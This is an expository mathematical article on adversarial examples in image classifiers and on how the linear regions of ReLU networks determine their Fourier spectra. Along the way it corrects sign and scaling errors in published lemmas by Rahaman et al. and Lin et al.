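# The Fourier spectrum of neural networks and their sensitivity to adversarial examples

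## Adversarial examples and the two meanings of frequency

A neural network that classifies images is a function that maps pixel values to a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The scores can vary slowly or quickly as the pixel values change. Fourier analysis measures how quickly by writing the function as a sum of waves. Since the late 2010s, several groups of researchers have used it to study a weakness of these networks: changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make the network give the wrong answer.

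An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image $x$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $x+r$ a different chosen label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The effect depends on more than the size of the change. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design, or trained on separate data, also misclassified some of the altered images, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one training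 run.

It also persists in newer systems. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) describes how models that answer questions about pictures inherit it from the image networks they contain.

### Measuring and finding small changes

The usual measure of a change $\delta$ is a norm, a single number for its size; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, defines the phenomenon by how small the norm can be. Two norms dominate the literature:

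$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

An L2 limit restricts the total size of the change to an image, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. An L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change every value by $\varepsilon$. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12. Changing just one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but that change is about 32 times the L-infinity limit.

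*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces, giving the altered image $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached similar losses nearly every time. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

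### Two Fourier transforms

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) defines the Fourier transform of a function $f$ of $d$ real inputs by the integral on the left below. The integral on the right recovers $f$ from its transform.

$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=\int f(\mathbf x)\,e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\mathbf x,\qquad f(\mathbf x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int \tilde f(\mathbf k)\,e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\mathbf k.$$

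The frequency $\mathbf k$ is a vector with one component for each input. The wave $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ oscillates as $\mathbf x$ moves in the direction of $\mathbf k$, repeating after a distance $2\pi/\|\mathbf k\|$, and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. The size of $\tilde f(\mathbf k)$ gives the amount of that wave in $f$, and these sizes together make up the spectrum. (Many networks grow without limit as the input grows, and then the integral does not converge in the ordinary sense. Rahaman and colleagues interpret it with the theory of distributions, which extends the Fourier transform to such functions.)

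When $f$ is an image network, $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is too large for computing the transform by sampling. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A grid with only two points per pixel would need $2^{784}$ evaluations of the network, roughly $10^{236}$.

A single image also has a Fourier transform, and that one is easy to compute. For a square image with $N$ pixels on a side, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, write the discrete Fourier transform as

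$$\hat X(u,v)=\sum_{p,\,q}e^{-2\pi i(pu+qv)/N}\,X(p,q).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the row and column of a pixel, and each runs from 0 to $N-1$. The coefficient at $(0,0)$ is the sum of all the pixels, or $N^2$ times the mean brightness. At $(N/2,N/2)$, for even $N$, the exponential alternates between +1 and −1 from each pixel to the next, forming a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, the finest pattern the grid can hold. The remaining coefficients correspond to stripes of various widths and directions. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by averaging the spectra of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

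### ReLU networks and their linear regions

The exact results on network spectra concern ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result $u$ if it is positive and zero otherwise ($\max(0,u)$). The final layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden units' outputs. The whole network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear.

A network with two hidden units is enough to see the pieces. It has two inputs and computes

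$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1).$$

This function solves the "exclusive or" problem. It outputs 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1. An input's activation pattern lists which units are on (1) and which are off (0), and the function has the same formula for all inputs that share a pattern.

| Inputs | Activation pattern | Output |
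|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2\le 0$ | (0, 0) | $0$ |
| $0<x_1+x_2\le 1$ | (1, 0) | $x_1+x_2$ |
| $x_1+x_2>1$ | (1, 1) | $2-x_1-x_2$ |

Each row describes a linear region, a part of input space with flat sides on which the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The three regions are parallel bands in the plane, as in the drawing of an exclusive-or network in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). The pattern (0, 1) never occurs, because the sum would have to be above 1 and at most 0. Had the two units switched on along lines that cross, all four patterns would have appeared. For a network of any size, Rahaman and colleagues write

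$$f(\mathbf x)=\sum_{\epsilon}1_{P_\epsilon}(\mathbf x)\,(W_\epsilon\mathbf x+b_\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ numbers the regions, $1_{P_\epsilon}$ equals 1 inside region $P_\epsilon$ and 0 outside it, and $W_\epsilon$ and $b_\epsilon$ are the slope and constant that hold there.

Researchers do not agree on what to count as one region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. Their example network with six hidden units has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The counts differ partly because neighbouring activation patterns can give the same affine function, and these patterns form two regions under some definitions but one under others. Region counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The choice of definition does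 not affect the Fourier transform, because cutting a region in two and keeping the same formula on both halves leaves the sum above unchanged.

### Response frequency and image frequency

"High frequency" can refer to a wave in the space of all possible inputs or to a pattern in one picture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two in *Frequency Principle*. Image frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across neighbouring pixels. An image of constant brightness has only frequency zero, and a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. Response frequency is the frequency of the network's input-output mapping. Their example is a classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, a function of 784 pixel values whose Fourier transform has 784 frequency coordinates. The coordinate $k_i$ describes how fast the output changes with the brightness of pixel $i$. They remark that if the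 function has significant content at large $k_i$, a small change to that pixel might cause a large change in the output, as in adversarial examples.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, call response frequency "function frequency", and "spatial frequency" is a common synonym for image frequency. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones, is a finding about response frequency, but *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) states that it holds for both kinds. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, dispute this and describe misconceptions about the two frequencies as widespread. They say that which image frequencies a network learns first depends on which ones dominate the training data. In photographs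 those are usually the low ones, which would explain why it is easy to think that spectral bias applies to image frequency too.

### Two classifiers that pull the frequencies apart

Suppose a linear classifier takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be the one-pixel checkerboard, +1 on light squares and −1 on dark ones. The classifier gives each image the score $s(x)=c\cdot x$, the total brightness on the light squares minus the total on the dark squares, and labels the image "yes" when the score is positive. This score depends only on the highest image frequency. Brightening the whole picture or adding horizontal or vertical stripes of any width doesn't affect it, because both totals change by the same amount. Subtracting a faint checkerboard $\varepsilon c$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ for each of the 1,024 pixels, so an image with a score of 10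 changes its label at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01, or two and a half brightness steps out of 255.

A linear model's score, however, changes at a constant rate along any straight path through input space, because the whole space is one linear region. The score therefore never oscillates, and its only response frequency is zero.

The sensitivity comes from adding up many small contributions, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a perturbation within the L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with $n$ even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. They tested this on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

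*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang, 2019) goes further than Xu and colleagues by stating that large changes in output after tiny changes in input "must correspond to high frequency components" of the network's spectrum. Linear classifiers are a counterexample, at least when the output is the score, though the claim would be defensible with "might" in place of "must". The label does contain high frequencies because it jumps at the boundary between classes, but this is true of any classifier that assigns more than one label, robust or not.

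For the opposite case, let $\mu(x)$ be the mean brightness of the image and let the score be $\sin(100\pi\,\mu(x))$. The score completes 50 oscillations as the image goes from black to white. Raising every pixel by 0.01 reverses the score's sign and flips the label, so this classifier is as fragile as the first one. But this perturbation is uniform, which is the lowest image frequency, and adding a checkerboard of any strength changes neither the mean nor the score. The response frequency is high because the wave repeats after a distance of 0.64 in input space, while the all-black and all-white images are 32 apart. Turning a single pixel from black to white advances the sine by only a twentieth of a cycle, so the fast oscillation appears only when the pixels change together.

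A ReLU network can do nearly the same thing. If the exclusive-or network above is used to classify two-pixel images, its output depends only on mean brightness, rising and falling once as brightness increases. With about a hundred hidden units, each adding a fold, the output becomes a zigzag with 50 peaks. The larger network's linear regions are slabs, very thin in the direction of brightness and wide in all the others.

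Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested a general form of this example. They added noise to the training labels in the shape of $\sin(2\pi f\langle X,F_k\rangle)$, where $F_k$ is a striped pattern of image frequency $k$, $\langle X,F_k\rangle$ is the amount of that pattern in the image $X$, and $f$ sets the response frequency. With $f$ held at 0.038, a network trained on CIFAR-10 learned the noise most readily when $k$ was low but not zero. So the two frequencies can be linked in a trained network, even though they are independent by definition. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not tell whether the link came from the makeup of photographs, the design of the network, or several causes at once.

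Adversarial examples have four competing explanations based on frequency. Lin and colleagues attribute them to small linear regions that training never reached, which is a claim about response frequency. The other three explanations concern image frequency. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute adversarial examples to reliance on fine image detail. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute them to convolution (the sliding filters of most image networks), and Yin and colleagues attribute them to the data together with the training method.

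## Computing a network's Fourier transform from its linear pieces

A ReLU network's formula changes only at the boundaries between its linear regions, and those boundaries determine its Fourier transform everywhere except at frequency zero. In this section, frequency means response frequency. With a single input, the regions are intervals, the boundaries are points, and the calculation takes a few lines.

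### One input

Let $f$ be a continuous piecewise linear function of one variable that is zero outside some interval. Its slope is constant on each piece and jumps by an amount $c_j$ at each breakpoint $x_j$. The second derivative $f''$ is therefore zero inside the pieces and has a spike (a Dirac delta) of weight $c_j$ at each breakpoint, so its transform is the sum of the terms $c_je^{-ikx_j}$. Integrating by parts twice shows that the transform of $f''$ also equals $-k^2\tilde f(k)$. Hence

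$$\tilde f(k)=-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j c_j\,e^{-ikx_j}.$$

The transform depends only on the positions and sizes of the slope changes. The magnitude of the sum is at most $\sum_j |c_j|$, so the transform falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$.

Three ReLUs make a hat:

$$h(x)=s\max(0,x+a)-2s\max(0,x)+s\max(0,x-a).$$

This function rises with slope $s$ from $x=-a$ to a peak of height $sa$ at 0, falls back to zero at $x=a$ and stays there. Its slope changes are $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, which gives

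$$\tilde h(k)=-\frac{s\,e^{ika}-2s+s\,e^{-ika}}{k^2}=\frac{2s(1-\cos ka)}{k^2}.$$

As $k$ approaches zero, this approaches $sa^2$, the area under the hat, because the transform at $k=0$ is the integral of the function. It is zero whenever $k$ is a nonzero multiple of $2\pi/a$ and equals $4s/k^2$ halfway between consecutive multiples. For $s=a=1$ the values are 1 at $k=0$, about 0.405 at $k=\pi$, zero at $2\pi$ and about 0.045 at $3\pi$. The peaks shrink as $k$ grows but never disappear, so the hat is not bandlimited (a bandlimited function has no Fourier content above some frequency). The same is true of any function with a corner, since every bandlimited function is smooth.

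### Networks that grow without bound

The exclusive-or network of the previous section is a hat function with its third ReLU missing. As a function of $t=x_1+x_2$, its output rises from 0 to 1, returns to 0 at $t=2$, and then keeps falling. Adding $\max(0,t-2)$ would keep it at 0 from there on. Most networks also lack this leveling, because their outermost regions extend to infinity and the output there grows in proportion to distance. This growth keeps the Fourier integral from converging. For a single ReLU, the integrand is $x\,e^{-ikx}$ for positive $x$. Its oscillations get larger as $x$ grows, so the integral never approaches a limit.

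Damping the ReLU slightly gives a usable answer. For any small positive $\varepsilon$,

$$\int_0^\infty x\,e^{-\varepsilon x}e^{-ikx}\,dx=\frac{1}{(\varepsilon+ik)^2},$$

and for $k\neq0$ this tends to $-1/k^2$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The slope-change formula gives the same result for one breakpoint at the origin with a slope change of 1.

The theory of tempered distributions turns this trick into a general definition. It describes $\tilde f$ through its integrals against test functions $\varphi$, which are smooth functions that fall off, along with all their derivatives, faster than any power of distance. Rahaman and colleagues use the standard rule

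$$\int\tilde f\,\varphi=\int f\,\tilde\varphi .$$

The right-hand side always converges, because $\tilde\varphi$ also decays fast enough to outweigh the linear growth of a ReLU network. The usual rules for transforming derivatives still apply, so the slope-change formula holds for $k \neq 0$. The formula is incomplete at $k=0$, because adding a straight line to $f$ changes the transform only at that frequency and leaves every $c_j$ unchanged.

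With several inputs, a single hidden unit $\max(0,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)$ varies only in the direction of $\mathbf w$, so its transform is zero except on one line through the origin of frequency space. In *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, Bresler and Nagaraj (2020) attribute this fact to earlier work on the benefits of depth. A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such units, so its spectrum lies on at most as many lines as it has units. A function that looks the same in every direction has a spectrum spread over all directions, and the number of units that one hidden layer needs to approximate some such functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A second hidden layer acts on the piecewise linear outputs of the first, so the spectrum can spread beyond these lines.

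Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images occupy only a bounded part of input space. Extra units could bring the network's output down to zero outside that range, as the third ReLU does for the hat, without changing the output on any image. This would change the network's spectrum, so the spectrum depends partly on how the network behaves on inputs that cannot be images.

### The sum over regions

For $d$ inputs, the divergence theorem takes the place of integration by parts. It equates the integral of a vector field's divergence over a volume with the field's total outflow through the surface. Suppose first that $f$ vanishes outside some bounded set, and consider the vector field $\mathbf k f(\mathbf x)e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$. Its outflow through a distant surface is zero, so its divergence integrates to zero:

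$$\int\left(\mathbf k\cdot\nabla f(\mathbf x)-ik^2f(\mathbf x)\right)e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\mathbf x=0,\qquad k=\|\mathbf k\|.$$

The second term is $-ik^2\tilde f(\mathbf k)$. In the first, the gradient equals the constant slope $W_\epsilon$ throughout region $P_\epsilon$, so the integral splits into one piece per region. Solving for $\tilde f$ gives

$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=-\frac{i}{k^2}\sum_\epsilon\tilde 1_{P_\epsilon}(\mathbf k)\,W_\epsilon\mathbf k .$$

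This is Lemma 1 of Rahaman and colleagues. The factor $\tilde 1_{P_\epsilon}$ is the transform of the region's indicator $1_{P_\epsilon}$, which is the integral of the wave $e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ over the region, so each term combines a region's slope with its shape. Because $f$ is continuous, the slopes alone determine how the pieces fit together, and the constants $b_\epsilon$ drop out. If $f$ jumped at a boundary, its gradient would contain spikes there and the formula would need extra terms. For networks that grow without bound, the same derivation works with tempered distributions in place of ordinary integrals.

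Rahaman and colleagues print the lemma with $i$ instead of $-i$. In the last step of their proof they divide by $-ik^2$, but by the previous line, they should divide by $ik^2$. The hat function confirms the correct sign. Its two sloping regions have slopes $s$ and $-s$, and the sum over them with $-i$ in front is $2s(1-\cos ka)/k^2$, as before. With $i$ in front, the area under the hat would be $-sa^2$ instead of $sa^2$. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) restates the lemma with the correct sign. The error doesn't affect the size of the transform or the decay rates that follow from it.

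The same sum can also run over boundaries. The sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in all $d$ input directions has the transform $-k^2\tilde f(\mathbf k)$. It vanishes inside every region and has a spike along each face $G$ between two regions, with a weight $c_G$ equal to the change in slope perpendicular to the face. Therefore

$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_G c_G\,\tilde 1_G(\mathbf k),$$

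where $\tilde 1_G$ is the integral of $e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ over the face. This is the one-dimensional formula again, with folds instead of breakpoints. Both versions require the integral of a wave over a shape with flat sides.

### From a polytope to its vertices

Diaz, Le and Robins (2016), in *Fourier Transforms of Polytopes, Solid Angle Sums, and Discrete Volume*, give a recursive method for such integrals, which they needed to count the grid points inside a polytope. (They write the wave as $e^{-2\pi i\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\mathbf x}$, so their $\boldsymbol\xi$ is $\mathbf k/2\pi$.) Applying the divergence theorem to $\mathbf k e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ over a polytope $P$ turns the integral over $P$ into integrals over its facets, the flat pieces of its boundary. The same step turns the integral over each facet into integrals over that facet's own facets, and so on down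 to the vertices.

For a face $F$ of any dimension, let $\mathbf k_F$ be the part of $\mathbf k$ that lies parallel to $F$. If $\mathbf k_F$ is zero, the wave is constant on $F$, and the integral is the volume of $F$ times the value of the wave at any of its points $\mathbf x_0$:

$$\tilde 1_F(\mathbf k)=\mathrm{vol}(F)\,e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x_0}.$$

Otherwise

$$\tilde 1_F(\mathbf k)=i\sum_{G}\frac{\mathbf k_F\cdot\mathbf N_G}{\|\mathbf k_F\|^2}\,\tilde 1_G(\mathbf k),$$

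where the sum runs over the facets $G$ of $F$ and $\mathbf N_G$ is the unit vector that points out of $F$ through $G$. (The volume of an edge is its length, and that of a vertex is 1.)

Take the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and write $\mathbf k=(u,v)$. The first step leads to its three edges. On the vertical edge from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the wave is $e^{-iu}e^{-ivy}$, whose integral is

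$$\frac{e^{-iu}-e^{-i(u+v)}}{iv}.$$

This has one term for each end of the edge. After the same step on the other two edges, the terms combine into

$$\tilde 1_P(u,v)=\frac{e^{-iu}}{uv}-\frac{1}{u(u+v)}-\frac{e^{-i(u+v)}}{v(u+v)}.$$

Each corner contributes one wave, divided by the product of two numbers that measure how fast the phase changes along the two edges meeting there. *Poly2Vec* (2024), a paper on encoding map shapes for machine learning, computes the transform of the same triangle, but its printed result is missing a factor $u$ in the denominator. *Constructing Infinite Sets of Orthogonal Exponentials for Convex Polytopes* (2019) uses the same corner-by-corner form for every simple polytope, meaning one with exactly $d$ edges at each vertex, provided that $\mathbf k$ is not perpendicular to any edge.

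When $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to an edge, one of the denominators is zero and the recursion stops early. For the triangle, setting $v=0$ makes the wave constant along the vertical edge. That edge then contributes its full length at once, and the transform is

$$\tilde 1_P(u,0)=\frac{i\,e^{-iu}}{u}-\frac{1-e^{-iu}}{u^2}.$$

The first term falls only as $1/u$, while every term in the general formula falls as the inverse square of the frequency. At $k=100$, the size of the transform is about 0.01 in this direction and at most 0.0005 at 30 degrees from it.

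Diaz and colleagues organise the recursion by chains of faces. A chain starts at the polytope, moves to a facet, then to a facet of that facet, and so on, until it reaches the first face on which the wave is constant. Each step multiplies the result by a factor of order $1/k$, so a chain of $n$ steps contributes a term of order $1/k^n$. For a tetrahedron, a chain has one step if $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to the facet in the chain, and two if $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to the edge in the chain but not to the facet before it. Every other chain ends at a vertex after three steps.

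Lemma 2 of Rahaman and colleagues states the result for any polytope $P$ that fills $d$ dimensions:

$$\tilde 1_P(\mathbf k)=\sum_{n=0}^{d}k^{-n}\,1_{G_n}(\mathbf k)\,D_n(\mathbf k).$$

Here $G_n$ is the set of frequencies perpendicular to some face of dimension $d-n$, and the coefficient $D_n$ stays bounded as $k$ grows along a fixed direction. The set $G_1$ consists of a few lines and $G_2$ of a few planes, and only $G_d$ fills all of frequency space. The $n=0$ term applies only at $\mathbf k=0$, where the transform is the volume of $P$.

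### How fast the spectrum decays

Lemma 1 contributes one more factor of $1/k$. Putting the two lemmas together gives Theorem 1 of Rahaman and colleagues, for a network with parameters $\theta$:

$$\tilde f_\theta(\mathbf k)=\sum_{n=0}^{d}k^{-(n+1)}\,1_{H_n^\theta}(\mathbf k)\,C_n(\theta,\mathbf k).$$

The set $H_n^\theta$ is the union of the sets $G_n$ of all the network's regions. In almost every direction only the last term is present, and the transform falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$. Along the normal to a face between two regions it can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$, the rate of the one-dimensional hat. The slow rate follows from the boundary version of the formula because the wave is constant on that face, so the face contributes its slope change times its area, divided by $k^2$.

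The two-input counterpart of the hat is the pyramid

$$p(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-|x_2|).$$

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute it, because $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The pyramid has a height of 1 and stands on a diamond with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$. Its folds are the diamond's four outer edges, with a slope change of $\sqrt2$, and the ridges along the two axes, with a slope change of $-2$. Adding up their contributions gives

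$$\tilde p(u,v)=\frac{4}{u^2-v^2}\left(\frac{\sin v}{v}-\frac{\sin u}{u}\right).$$

| Direction of $\mathbf k$ | Transform | Decay | Size at $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along an input axis, $(k,0)$ | $4\left(1-\frac{\sin k}{k}\right)/k^2$ | $k^{-2}$ | about 0.0004 |
| Along a diagonal, $u=v=k/\sqrt2$ | $2(\sin u-u\cos u)/u^3$ | $k^{-2}$ | at most 0.0004 |
| At 30° to an axis | general formula | $k^{-3}$ | at most 0.000025 |

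The spectrum decays faster in all directions except the axes, which are normal to the ridges, and the diagonals, which are normal to the outer edges. For this reason, *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* warns against describing a network's spectrum with a single exponent.

This difference between directions grows with the number of inputs. For a network on MNIST digits, where $d=784$, doubling the frequency along a face normal divides the leading term by 4, while doubling it in a typical direction eventually divides the upper bound on the transform by $2^{785}$, or about $10^{236}$.

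Both rates describe the limit as $k$ goes to infinity. At a finite frequency, the slow rate also holds close to a normal. The pyramid's transform at $(100,\,0.1)$ is nearly the same as at $(100,\,0)$, because a wave with frequency 0.1 along the ridge hardly changes over the ridge's length. The slow rate therefore holds in a strip around each normal, with a width of roughly one over the length of the fold. The fast rate can also require a high frequency. In a typical direction in 784 dimensions, each component of $\mathbf k$ is only about $k/28$, so even for a cube of side 1 the steep fall begins only once $k$ is well above 28.

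Theorem 1 is also best read as an upper bound on the coefficients. Rahaman and colleagues write that the coefficients are $\Theta(1)$, which would bound them away from zero as well as from above. The lower bound fails because the hat's transform is exactly zero at every nonzero multiple of $2\pi/a$, but their proof uses only the upper bound. They also bound the coefficients by a quantity of order $N_fL_f$, the number of regions times the steepest slope in the network (its Lipschitz constant). This bound can be very loose, because contributions from neighbouring regions often cancel. In a network with one hidden layer, they cancel completely in almost every direction, which is why its spectrum lies on lines.

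The decay rates depend on the pieces being linear. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous everywhere and smooth except at zero, yet its transform falls only as $k^{-1.5}$. They also use the theorem to explain why networks learn low frequencies first in training.

### A second route, through simplices

Lin and colleagues derived the spectrum another way, for use in their explanation of adversarial examples. They divide every region into simplices, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions, and transform each simplex with the same formula.

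The derivation starts with a network of $n$ inputs whose units have no added constants. Every boundary between linear regions then passes through the origin, so the regions are cones. The derivation divides each cone into narrower cones spanned by exactly $n$ vectors, then restricts the inputs to the unit cube. Extra cuts ensure that the same input is the largest throughout each cone, so requiring that input to be at most 1 trims the cone to a simplex with one corner at the origin. An invertible matrix $\mathbf A_q$ maps the $q$-th simplex onto the standard simplex, which has its corners at the origin and at distance 1 along each axis. If the network has added constants, the derivation treats the constant as one more input. The result then describes a function of $n+1$ inputs, and the actual network is the slice of that function where the last input equals 1.

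Their Lemma 2.6 gives the transform of the standard simplex's indicator. Without the factor $(2\pi)^{-n/2}$, which comes from a different Fourier convention, it is

$$S(\boldsymbol\omega)=(-i)^n\sum_{r=0}^{n}\frac{e^{-i\omega_r}}{\prod_{r'\neq r}(\omega_{r'}-\omega_r)},\qquad \omega_0=0.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\omega$ is the frequency vector, and the sum has one term per corner, as for the triangle. This lemma is correct. For $n=1$, the formula reduces to $(1-e^{-i\omega})/(i\omega)$, the transform of the interval from 0 to 1.

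Their Theorem 2.7 then gives the transform of the network as

$$\sum_q\mathbf w_q\mathbf B_q\,\nabla S(\boldsymbol\omega\mathbf B_q),$$

where $\mathbf w_q$ is the slope on simplex $q$ and $\mathbf B_q$ is the inverse of $\mathbf A_q$. Two factors are missing. On each simplex the network computes $\mathbf w_q\cdot\mathbf x$, and substituting $\mathbf y=\mathbf A_q\mathbf x$ changes the volume element to $d\mathbf x=|\det\mathbf A_q|^{-1}d\mathbf y$. What remains is an integral of $\mathbf y\,e^{-i\bar{\boldsymbol\omega}\cdot\mathbf y}$ over the standard simplex, with $\bar{\boldsymbol\omega}=\boldsymbol\omega\mathbf B_q$. Differentiating $S$ brings down a factor of $-i\mathbf y$, so this integral is $i\nabla S(\bar{\boldsymbol\omega})$. The corrected theorem is

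$$F(\boldsymbol\omega)=i\sum_q\frac{1}{|\det\mathbf A_q|}\,\mathbf w_q\mathbf B_q\,\nabla S(\boldsymbol\omega\mathbf B_q).$$

We can confirm both factors on a single interval. Let the function be $wx$ between 0 and $a$, and zero elsewhere. At frequency zero its transform is its integral, $wa^2/2$. The matrix $\mathbf A_q$ is the number $1/a$, its inverse is $a$, and the derivative of $S$ at zero is $-i/2$, so the corrected formula gives $i\cdot a\cdot wa\cdot(-i/2)=wa^2/2$. The printed version gives $-iwa/2$, which is imaginary, although the integral of a real function must be real. For $a=0.01$ its magnitude is also a hundred times too large.

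Lin and colleagues add that the determinant of $\mathbf A_q$ is proportional to the volume of the region. The relation is the reverse. The matrix stretches a simplex of volume $V_q$ onto one of volume $1/n!$, so

$$|\det\mathbf A_q|=\frac{1}{n!\,V_q},$$

and a small region has a large determinant. The factor missing from the theorem is therefore $n!\,V_q$, which shrinks with the region. Leaving it out makes small regions look far more important than they are.

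An independent derivation supports the correction. *Convolutional Neural Networks on non-uniform geometrical signals using Euclidean spectral transformation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes the Fourier transform of three-dimensional shapes made of simplices. Its formula for one simplex is the same sum over corners, multiplied by a "content distortion factor" of $n!$ times the volume.

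Both methods involve a denominator that is zero at some frequencies. The transform is still finite there, but a computer would divide by zero. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to the corner positions. *Lattice points in algebraic cross-polytopes and simplices* (2016) instead gives a formula for simplices that is valid at every frequency, and handles other polytopes by cutting them into simplices.

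The two routes also transform slightly different functions. Lemma 1 assumes that $f$ is continuous, whereas Lin and colleagues cut the network off at the faces of the unit cube, where its output generally jumps to zero. A jump makes the transform decay more slowly than a fold does. Along the axis of a single pixel, the transform of the cut-off network typically falls only as $1/k$. This slowest-decaying part comes from the cube's faces and would be there even if the network had no folds. The jumps between neighbouring simplices inside the cube cancel in the sum.

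### Image networks

With one or two inputs, anyone can evaluate these formulas directly. For an image network the number of regions makes that hopeless. A layer of $N$ units cuts an $n$-dimensional input space along $N$ hyperplanes, and for almost all weights with added constants the number of pieces is

$$\binom N0+\binom N1+\dots+\binom Nn.$$

Lin and colleagues apply this formula to 1,000 units and 200 inputs and estimate the result at roughly $10^{200}$, but it is closer to $10^{216}$. This figure is for a single layer with fewer inputs than even an MNIST digit has pixels.

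Counting the regions is itself hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that finding the exact number is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region they examined. This means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time method can estimate the number even to within an exponential factor.

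These worst-case results about counting don't by themselves prove that the transform is intractable. For example, the regions of a network with one hidden layer are #P-hard to count, but its transform over the whole input space needs only one term per unit. This works because each unit has a single flat boundary, which units in later layers generally lack.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost all weights, a region of a fully connected network has on average at most $2d$ neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. For MNIST, where $d = 784$, the limit is 1,568. Each face is shared by two neighbouring regions, so the sum over boundaries has at most $d$ times as many terms as the sum over regions. In trained networks, the average number of neighbours came close to $2d$ as the networks grew, and regions that contained data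 points tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

Gaines and Bi also found that one can get from any region to any other by crossing at most $(m+1)^\ell$ faces, where $m$ is the width of the widest layer and $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With two hidden layers of 100 units, it is 10,201, so a short route connects any two regions even when the total number of regions is enormous.

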